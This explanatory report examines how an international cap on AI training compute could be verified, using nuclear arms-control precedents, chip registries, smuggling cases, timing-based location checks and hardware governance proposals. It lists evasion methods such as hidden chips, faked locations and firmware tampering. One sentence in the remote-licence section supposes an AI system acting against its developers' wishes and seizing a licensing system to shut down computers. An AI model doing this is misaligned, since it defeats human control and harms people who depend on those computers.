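An AI agreement would require states to give up some secrecy by revealing where their chips are and letting inspectors near them. Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA, and the two superpowers disclosed their missile bases to each other. States have also allowed inspectors close to secret centrifuge and warhead designs. If states could use chips to prove compliance without revealing data or weights, as Shavit hoped, the remaining worry would be the presence of foreign inspectors, which states have accepted before.

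Based on his inspection estimates, Baker thinks states could also bear that cost if the rules covered only very large training runs. Adding the verification features to chips would cost money too, and he is counting on research to make this cheap enough.

Governments rarely accept intrusive checks all at once. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, extended its checks to all of a state's declared facilities over the 1960s, and began looking for undeclared ones in the 1990s. The superpowers first relied on satellites, then inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles, and later their long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI whose powers and methods are flexible enough to expand, so that governments can close its gaps when they have the political will. A first agreement might, for example, cover only a few dozen data centres but let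 its governing board add sites and new equipment by majority vote. The IAEA could introduce new technology by such votes within its existing agreements, while changes that national parliaments had to ratify took years longer.

His two preparations are to develop private, secure and affordable ways of checking hardware, and to set up an initial system that is easy to extend. He concludes that with both in place, verification for AI would be manageable in this sense.

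The conclusion is conditional, and most of the technical difficulty is in meeting the first condition. A cloth cover was enough to let inspectors count warheads without learning secrets. The equivalent for training runs is a secure Proof-of-Training-Transcript protocol, which Shavit left as an open problem. Nuclear history is a reason to look for such a protocol, but it is not evidence that one exists.

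Baker's definition of "manageable" is also generous, because the precedents for different problems come from different treaties. The countries that accept the IAEA's frequent inspections have no nuclear weapons. The United States and China are exempt, apart from the facilities they have volunteered. The superpowers inspected each other's most sensitive bases, but their treaties allowed only 10 to 28 inspections a year. Monthly visits to 200 data centres would mean 2,400 a year, many of them in two rival great powers, and no nuclear treaty has required rivals to accept inspections that often.

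Starting small also has a drawback. The IAEA took about three decades to progress from inspecting research reactors to seriously searching for undeclared sites, and it began that search only after nearly missing Iraq's bomb programme. Yoon et al. point out that the nuclear system still has significant gaps and that the pace of AI leaves less time to build a verification system for it. Other states could still dismantle Iraq's programme after its discovery, but they could not recall model weights that had been copied, so an AI agency would have less room to learn from such a failure.

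### What happened to the nuclear systems after 2023

Two of the verification systems in Baker's study have since lost much of their access, in both cases because a state stopped letting inspectors in rather than outwitting them.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and said it would not resume unless Washington ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms talks. Russia promised to respect the limits on weapons but stopped sending data. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, the United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspections.

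The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not agree. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. No negotiations on a successor had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

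The United States could still monitor Russia to some extent without inspections. The State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists says this judgement came from national technical means. A compute cap would have a weaker fallback, because satellites cannot show what the chips inside a data centre are doing.

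The federation considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory in the near future without a major change in relations. It therefore proposes arms control that relies on satellites and other remote sensing. This is serious evidence that the inspections of 1987 to 2020 are a poor guide to what great powers would accept now. China is the harder case, because it rejects numerical limits on its nuclear arsenal and has no history of mutual inspections like those between Washington and Moscow. But the Soviet Union changed its mind about inspections between 1972 and 1987, so the present refusals may not be permanent.

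In Iran, inspectors have lost track of material they had already verified. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol by the time Baker wrote, but the IAEA still inspected its declared facilities. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency planned to inspect the plant the next day, but that day Israel began a bombing campaign that the United States joined. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

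Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities since. Its stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, and that a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought new strikes on nuclear sites. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)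 from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

This is not a failure of detection by Baker's measure, since everyone knows what the inspectors cannot see. But it shows how much even the best-tested part of the nuclear system depends on the inspected country's continued consent. A similar loss of access would be worse under a compute cap, because 13,000 H100 chips at full speed could have completed five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, one after another, in the seventeen months from June 2025 to November 2026.

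Iran's experience may also make governments more reluctant to declare sites. Israel almost certainly did not plan its campaign overnight in response to the Isfahan declaration, but an enemy could use a list of declared data centres to choose what to bomb. Washington and Moscow could share the locations of their missile bases because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China could also retaliate this way, but most countries that a worldwide cap would cover could not.

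### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Baker thought states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a relatively low priority in 2023. He expected this difference to shrink if the risks became more pressing. Talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in earnest only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* notes that AI has had nothing like Hiroshima, but warns that the shock of the bombings does not fully explain why leaders tried to stop nuclear weapons spreading.

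Governments can also act on a forecast, before the danger arrives. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent this. But the two superpowers were restricting other countries, while a compute cap would restrict the leaders in AI themselves. The arms-limitation treaties, which have just lapsed, are therefore the closer precedent.

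Critics make the broader objection that AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejected an IAEA for AI soon after the first calls for one. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for specific sectors. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical-weapons regimes the strongest precedents for binding limits.

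Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found that many uses of the comparison do not need the two technologies to be alike. Learning that a successful nuclear method would fail for AI is useful, for example. This argument supports Baker's historical research better than his conclusion, which requires the problems of verification to be similar, though AI and nuclear weapons can differ in other ways. A government might regulate AI in hospitals or banks well with sector-specific rules and still not know whether another government has exceeded a training limit.

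The political scientists Coe and Vaynman make a more precise objection. They argue that arms control is rare because verification intrusive enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets as well. Treaties succeed most easily when inspectors can readily tell the restricted military technology from its civilian uses, and when it is not closely integrated with the rest of a state's economy and forces. AI meets both conditions poorly, so *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Coe and Vaynman's work to AI, considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed.

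Shavit's air-gapped cluster is meant to avoid this trade-off, because inspectors would learn little more from it than whether a training run had complied. Baker's first preparation therefore addresses the right problem. If that preparation fails, the theory predicts that rivals will race rather than accept inspections.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, stress that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on either side can repeat. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious problem for treaties on how military AI may behave, the subject of their paper, but a smaller one for a compute cap, because inspectors would only have to add up the FLOP in a training run.

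However, one part of the nuclear method does not carry over to software. If someone removes 25 kilograms of uranium, material accounts can show that it is missing, but copying a model leaves the original intact, so no account will show a loss. An AI agency could keep such accounts only for chips, and Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control has no clear equivalent to checking how someone has used information technology.

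Inspections at the IAEA's shortest regular interval, one month, would also usually find the evidence too late. A cluster equal to 1.4 million H100s, running at 30% of its rated speed, would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

The record of other arms treaties is less encouraging than that of the nuclear ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of suspected sites on request, but that none has ever been carried out. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and states have violated it. Baker studied nuclear arms control, the field where governments had invested most in verification.

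Environmental sampling would be the hardest nuclear verification method to replace. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, and inspectors found them at all three suspected Iranian sites even though Iran denied activity there. Training a model leaves no known comparable residue. If a government moved its chips out of a secret building before inspectors arrived, swabbing the floor would not reveal what the chips had been used for. An AI agency with the access rights of the Additional Protocol would still lack the test that made those rights so useful, and would depend even more on intelligence tips and records of where the chips had gone.

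## How could chips that nobody declared be found?

Random sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. If a state declared a million chips and hid 13,000 more, inspectors could check every declared chip and still never find a snapshot from the hidden ones. Shavit acknowledges that unmonitored chips therefore set a minimum size for the training runs his system can reliably detect. A state could reach 10²⁶ FLOP undetected by running 13,000 hidden H100s for three months, or 1,300 for about two and a half years.

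Inspectors can track each chip from the factory, so that none can disappear unnoticed, and search for places where undeclared chips may be running.

### Following chips from the factory

Shavit proposes a directory that lists the owner of every AI chip. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, which efficient AI chips need, so monitors could count their output by, for example, filming key machines continuously. The factories send silicon wafers, each holding many chips, to other plants that cut and package them. There are more of these plants, so Shavit wants secure transport and a known holder at every step. If a batch went missing, the last holder would be responsible. The directory would link each chip's serial number to its final owner, who would have to report any resale or damage. Inspectors would test the directory when they check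 serial numbers during their ordinary sampling.

Sastry and colleagues propose a similar international registry, with a unique identifier for each chip and a duty to report transfers, though they note that it raises questions about owners' privacy. The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of chips and their locations as highly feasible within a year. Its registry would also cover data centres that hold no AI chips but could be converted. The threshold would be a power use of about one megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, and thousands to tens of thousands of data centres are that large. A state using a single smaller site would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

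Counting chips at the factory is difficult because some chips on every wafer are defective. If a factory made a million working chips and falsely reported 2% of them as scrap, it would have 20,000 working chips that appeared in no directory. Inspectors would also have to check that rejected chips were destroyed.

### One diverted shipment, layer by layer

In an appendix, Baker describes a hypothetical treaty that requires states to declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. States may keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. He lists the ways a state could break these rules and matches each to several methods of detection, most of which have precedents in nuclear arms control.

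A government could report that a declared data centre has received 100,000 H100s, but divert 13,000 of them on the way and install them in a warehouse. To detect this, Baker proposes recording the whole journey with video cameras and putting GPS devices on the vehicles. The government would have to interfere with this equipment to hide the diversion, and a gap in the record would be suspicious.

Inspectors would then visit the declared data centre, choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 13% of the shipment were missing, a sample of 20 would include at least one missing chip 94% of the time. The operator might claim that it had just shipped a missing chip elsewhere, so Baker suggests a minimum stay at each site before a chip can move on. He also wants visits at short notice and random times, which would make it harder to bring the missing chips back.

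If the chips reached the warehouse undetected, other governments could look for the building with satellites. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 13,000 H100s need about 17 megawatts before cooling. Governments could also watch for purchases of data centre equipment. If either method raised suspicion, the treaty would allow a challenge inspection, a visit to a site the state had not declared. Inspectors could also interview staff and collect tips.

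Baker counts at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites. At least two cover getting the chips there, two cover hosting them, and human sources are another. He counts random inspections, cameras and human sources as three layers against tampering with declared chips. He tentatively calls the system highly reliable and thinks some layers, including the serial-number checks, could each catch a violation at least 90% of the time.

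These figures are Baker's judgements, because nobody has run the system. Five independent layers that each worked half the time would catch 97% of attempts, but one determined government could defeat several at once by controlling the guards, the cameras and the local builders. A challenge inspection also needs a prior suspicion, and the IAEA's experience with secret sites suggests that this usually comes from intelligence agencies. Baker describes the system to show that reliable accounts are possible with familiar methods, and does not recommend it as policy.

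The strongest layers also work only for chips recorded in the accounts. If the government in the example had bought its 13,000 chips years before the treaty, their shipment would not have been monitored and no recorded serial numbers would be missing, so other governments would have to find the warehouse itself.

### Ten methods for finding violations

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to find unauthorised data centres and training runs, and groups them by whose cooperation each requires. The first group, which the paper calls national technical means, includes anything a government can do without the suspect's permission, not just the usual satellites and sensors. Access-dependent methods need the suspect's consent, and hardware-dependent ones need an agreement covering the main chip manufacturers.

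| Group | Method | What it could reveal | How a cheat could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Cooling units, moving equipment and heat, even from a concealed building | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large cluster | Disguise the power use, or build inside a power station |
| | Whistleblowers | Secret sites that cannot be seen from outside | Keep the project small and secret |
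| | Customs data | A surge of chip imports that declared sites cannot explain | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| | Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips, tampering and records of training | Hide hardware or falsify logs |
| | Chip-factory inspections | The number and type of chips made | Hide production capacity |
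| | Inspections of AI developers | Unauthorised code and poor safeguards | Hide the code, or work in an organisation not registered as a developer |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | The movement of each chip | Modify the chip or fake its location |
| | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden operations, or too many chips linked together | Modify the firmware, or spread training across sites |

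Wasil and colleagues consider the first group of methods a valuable starting point because governments already use them for other treaties. But these methods cannot show what software a known data centre is running, and a state that works hard at concealment may defeat them. Inspections can establish more, but the suspected state may refuse them as invasive. Hardware methods could reveal less private information and make inspections much more effective, but they need further research and would not cover chips already in circulation. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will make up for one another's weaknesses.

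Evidence from energy monitoring can be rough. Dividing a site's power by the power each chip needs gives an upper limit on its computing capacity. If spies learned that a building's servers drew 55 megawatts, and guessed that the chips were H100s, the limit would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. But a cluster serving customers rather than training a model could draw the same power. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

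They compiled the methods from published research and informal interviews with experts, and say the process was not systematic. They give a precedent for each method but do not estimate how often it would find a hidden site. They recommend exercises in which one team invents ways to cheat and another tries to catch it. Some precedents differ considerably from the problem of finding hidden chips. For whistleblowing, they cite the $83 million that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, paid to three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. An engineer at a secret government data centre would have no comparable office to approach, and might face prison.

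### What smugglers have achieved

The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is the best available test of the methods that need no consent. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, uses most of them. It draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence and tips from industry, and sends officials abroad to check on buyers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2% of the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

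If all 450,000 chips were as fast as an H100 and one owner could link them, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days at full speed. At a more realistic 30% of rated speed, they would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. The chips went to many buyers, so such a cluster probably doesn't exist, but a government could buy or seize them to build one.

The estimate of smuggled chips comes from statistical models by Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, and nobody knows the actual total. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for that total. If those schemes account for half of all smuggled chips, the total is twice the known amount, and if they account for a tenth, it is ten times as much. Any estimate of a treaty partner's hidden chips would have the same uncertainty.

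Some known smuggling schemes are large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg investigation into more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A market vendor in Shenzhen arranged another shipment worth over $100 million. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes a ring that sold $2.5 billion of smuggled Nvidia hardware, or about 67,000 chips at the price per chip in the Russian case.

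Shavit's directory is meant to address a weakness that smugglers exploit: a chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules.

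Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and is now under federal investigation. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared Huang's two written statements. On 1 December he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Two days later he said only that he had not believed it was doing so. Nvidia, the world's largest AI chip company, could not give Congress a firm account of where one major customer's chips had gone. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told Nvidia.

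US officials have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can expose a smuggling route, but they cover only shipments that officials already suspect.

The smuggling is a weaker test of Baker's full system, since export controls have no worldwide register, no cameras on shipments and no right to inspect Chinese data centres. It does show what happens without those measures, none of which would apply to a country outside a treaty. Catching some smugglers also did not recover most of the chips. That may be acceptable to an export-control officer who wants to disrupt large smuggling rings, but the chips that got through could still be used to exceed a compute cap.

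### Chips sold before tracking began

Even a perfect registry would begin after manufacturers had sold many chips that nobody tracked. Shavit wrote in 2023 that they had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He warned that many lacked the security features his system needs, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. By late 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million.

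Sellers' records would be a good place to start, since five American companies own 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks. The other 29% is harder to trace. If it amounted to 5.8 million H100s and owners failed to declare only 5% of them, those 290,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in four days at full speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could fit existing chips with a device that checks what they do, but they would have to find the chips first.

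Shavit expected old chips to matter less as new ones became faster. If world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, today's stock would be only about 6% of the total in three years. That helps with a cap that rises along with the largest runs, but not with a fixed one, because old chips can perform as many FLOP as before until they fail. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that newer training methods can combine different types of chip, so a cheater could add unregistered old chips to a run on registered chips and push it over the limit.

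The other way to find old chips would be to search for the sites from outside, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Satellite images and public records have revealed much about the largest AI data centres. Yet the 86 sites that Epoch AI lists hold only 44% of the world's AI compute, even though few of their owners were hiding anything. Most AI compute is therefore outside these conspicuous sites, though the other 56% does not measure how often satellites fail, because Epoch AI concentrates on very large sites. A hidden cluster drawing 17 megawatts would be far smaller than the 100-megawatt sites that analysts find most easily.

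### Locating a chip by the speed of light

A chip could also help prove where it is. GPS is a poor tool for this, because an owner can feed the receiver false signals. In 2024 Brass and Aarne proposed timing the chip's replies instead, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server times the exchange. Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres from the server.

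If a server in Singapore messages a chip and receives a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. This rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds even if the signal travelled in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre moves about a third more slowly. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, so a quick reply to a server in a permitted country is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply is inconclusive.

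The weak point is the key, because an owner who extracts it can use a small device in Singapore to impersonate a chip in Shenzhen. If every chip has a different key, the owner would have to extract each one separately. Brass and Aarne think a software-only version is feasible and fairly cheap. They acknowledge that it is much less precise than GPS but consider it precise enough for export controls, and they think it would work better alongside a chip registry.

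The CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared timing checks with GPS, video inspections, inventory software and other options. They concluded that only timing checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, timing checks still have serious limits, and inspectors would be useful for following up suspicious results.

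A compute cap would require more precise location checks than export controls do, because inspectors would need to know whether a chip is in a declared building, not just which country it is in. Even if a server inside the declared hall required a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, it would accept one from a chip 15 kilometres away. The time the chip takes to sign its reply adds further uncertainty. A chip at a secret site would not reply at all. Inspectors would learn which serial number was missing and who last owned it, which would help, but they would still have to find the building.

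### Law and products in late 2026

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

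The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. In November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account fits Brass and Aarne's view that software would be enough.

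The March text of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms such as timing checks and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text does not require random or short-notice visits, so a smuggler warned of an audit could move the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors avoid predictable visits for the same reason. The bill gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will sell the equivalent of about 80 million H100s in 2027, more than in all previous years combined.

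In July lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the location requirement was not yet law.

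Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It lets owners prove the identity and location of their chips, and it supplies records for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips must use the tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 0.5% of the AI chips shipped by late 2025.

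The bill and the tool serve American export policy, and neither would give China any assurance about American chips. The bill covers products in foreign countries but not those in US data centres. Chinese inspectors would have to trust records that an American company collects for an American agency, and those records would not include Huawei's chips.

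## Which methods were ready by the end of 2024, and what could stand in for the rest?

Locating a chip does not limit what it computes. If a chip in a declared building joins a forbidden training run, snapshots and registers can at most produce evidence for other governments to act on. In 2024 several groups therefore studied chips with built-in limits, for instance blocking them from joining a large cluster or stopping them when a licence ran out. Most of these groups thought such chips were years away. In November two researchers proposed letting foreign inspectors do much of the work until the technology was ready.

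### Limits built into the chip

Sastry and colleagues describe several limits that manufacturers might build into AI chips. One, a networking limit, would let a chip exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of approved chips, but only very slowly with any others. This would prevent an owner from joining many small groups into the large cluster that frontier training needs. It would not affect gamers, because games do not need many chips, but it might also slow scientific work that does need them.

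With a remote licence, a small extra processor on the chip would hold a certificate signed by a regulator, and the chip would slow down or stop if the regulator did not renew it. A government could enforce its export controls this way, since a smuggled chip would soon become useless. But a hacker, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could take control of the licensing system and shut down computers that people depend on.

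Under multi-party approval, chips would start a large run only after several governments or other bodies had each signed the job with its own secret key. Nuclear weapons have a similar lock, the permissive action link, which one person cannot open alone. Each party would gain a veto, which it might use for reasons unrelated to safety. Each would also need to know enough about the run to judge the risk, and developers may regard those details as secret.

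Sastry and colleagues propose these measures as subjects for research and call them highly speculative. They warn that any addition to a chip will probably create new security risks.

### What chips on sale could already do

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers point out in *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, January 2024) that ordinary products already contain much of what a licensing scheme needs. iPhones block unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Leading AI chips have similar features, including a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A program running there could report to a regulator how much compute a job had used without revealing the code or data.

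Manufacturers did not usually design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and under a treaty that attacker may be the chip's owner. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the features strong enough. Every data-centre AI chip would then carry a security module that stopped the chip from working unless its firmware and licence were up to date.

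CNAS suggested introducing the protection in stages. Manufacturers could first add licences to exported chips through a firmware update. They could then make chips tamper-evident, so that any interference would leave marks that occasional inspections could find. Later generations would be tamper-proof, reducing the need for inspections.

The other study addressed a request from the US Commerce Department, which in October 2023 had asked for technical ways to stop exported chips from training the most capable models and suggested that it might exempt chips with such features from export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined two candidates, Fixed Set and Offline Licensing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Fixed Set is a networking limit of the kind that Sastry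 and colleagues had in mind, and Offline Licensing cuts a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND noted that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, power use and link traffic. A manufacturer could add circuits that enforce a licensed maximum. But the existing counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. The team also warned that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

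Whether 1% of normal speed is slow enough depends on the size of the cluster. At that rate, 13,000 H100s would need about 24 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but a cluster with the computing power of 1.4 million H100s would need 12 weeks.

Counting each chip's FLOP is also a poor way to enforce a compute cap, because the cap applies to a single training run. If 100,000 H100s ran models for customers for three months at 30% of their rated speed, they would perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without breaking any rule. The regulator would still have to find out what the chips had been used for before renewing their licences.

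Little had changed by December. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri reported that Nvidia's latest chips could verify their firmware and block a return to older versions, though these protections would probably fail against someone with physical access. They thought manufacturers could introduce country-level location checks immediately, while networking limits and licences for higher-stakes uses needed more research. They opposed letting governments shut down chips at will, and preferred licences that a chip would use up as it ran.

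### A processor to guard the processor

The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) sets a more ambitious goal. HEG stands for hardware-enabled guarantee. A separate processor inside each device would check the AI chip's work against a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a computation. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by skilled physical tampering, without permanently breaking the device. Decision-makers should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

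A month later, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed mechanisms that manufacturers could add to AI chips. A "guarantee processor" would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor all instructions and data going in and out. It could add up the FLOP in a run, control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or prove that the chip had not done something. If anyone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and might blow fuses to disable the chip permanently.

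According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the technology would work, but they expected early versions to compromise on security and thought that strong physical protection could take several years. They also thought fully automatic on-device checks were unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as a violation of sovereignty. Even so, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that the technology's most distinctive advantages would be in international governance.

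### Inspectors in place of technology

In November 2024 Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which describes how the United States and China could check each other before most of this hardware existed. They assume that the cheating party is one of the world's most capable states, has the chips in its own buildings and will spend billions to avoid detection. A good measure should therefore make a violation more than a hundred times slower or more expensive, though weaker measures may help in combination. They also assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

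They mainly argue that governments can use access in place of new technology. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but inspectors who can enter a data centre, examine the machines and, if necessary, read the code can establish many of the same facts without those methods. They illustrate this with three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and showing that tests of a model are genuine.

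A state would show where its chips are by declaring every data centre that holds them. Inspectors would count the chips and check a random sample against a register. Because the owner could move the chips the day after a visit, cameras would watch them permanently and monitors would check what passed through the gates, as American and Soviet monitors once did at missile plants. Visits alone can fail, as when a smuggler, according to CNAS, installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

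Scher and Thiergart suggested moving chips into a small number of sites, where their owners could keep using them remotely. That would make inspection cheaper, but it would also let an enemy hit many chips by attacking a few sites. Chips that could prove their location securely would make much of this inspection unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart thought such chips were at least two years away, because it was unclear whether existing chips could protect their secret keys from a state.

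### Proving that chips are not training

Proving that known chips are not taking part in a large training run is harder. A state could switch the chips off, and inspectors could confirm this from the power supply, but the state would then be unable to use them for anything else. It could instead let inspectors read the code running on them, which takes no new technology. But the code would reveal model designs and weights, which a government might guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

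Scher and Thiergart's most promising alternative is a networking limit that needs no new chips. Operators would divide the chips into pods of, say, 128, connect the chips within each pod at full speed, and allow very little data to pass between pods. Inspectors would check the cables and switches, and cameras would show whether anyone changed them. Nobody would need to see the code. Scher and Thiergart thought states could set this up in less than a year.

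A pod can still serve customers because a language model's output is tiny compared with the data that training moves between pods. Suppose, as an invented example, that each pod is limited to 10 megabytes per second. A pod writing 100,000 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, would use 4% of that. Training a model with a trillion weights would require each pod to send the others a correction for every weight at every step. At two bytes each, the corrections come to two terabytes, which would take 2.3 days to send. At that rate, a three-month run of 18,000 steps would last more than a century. Training on a single pod would avoid the limit, but a pod of 128 H100s at full speed would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

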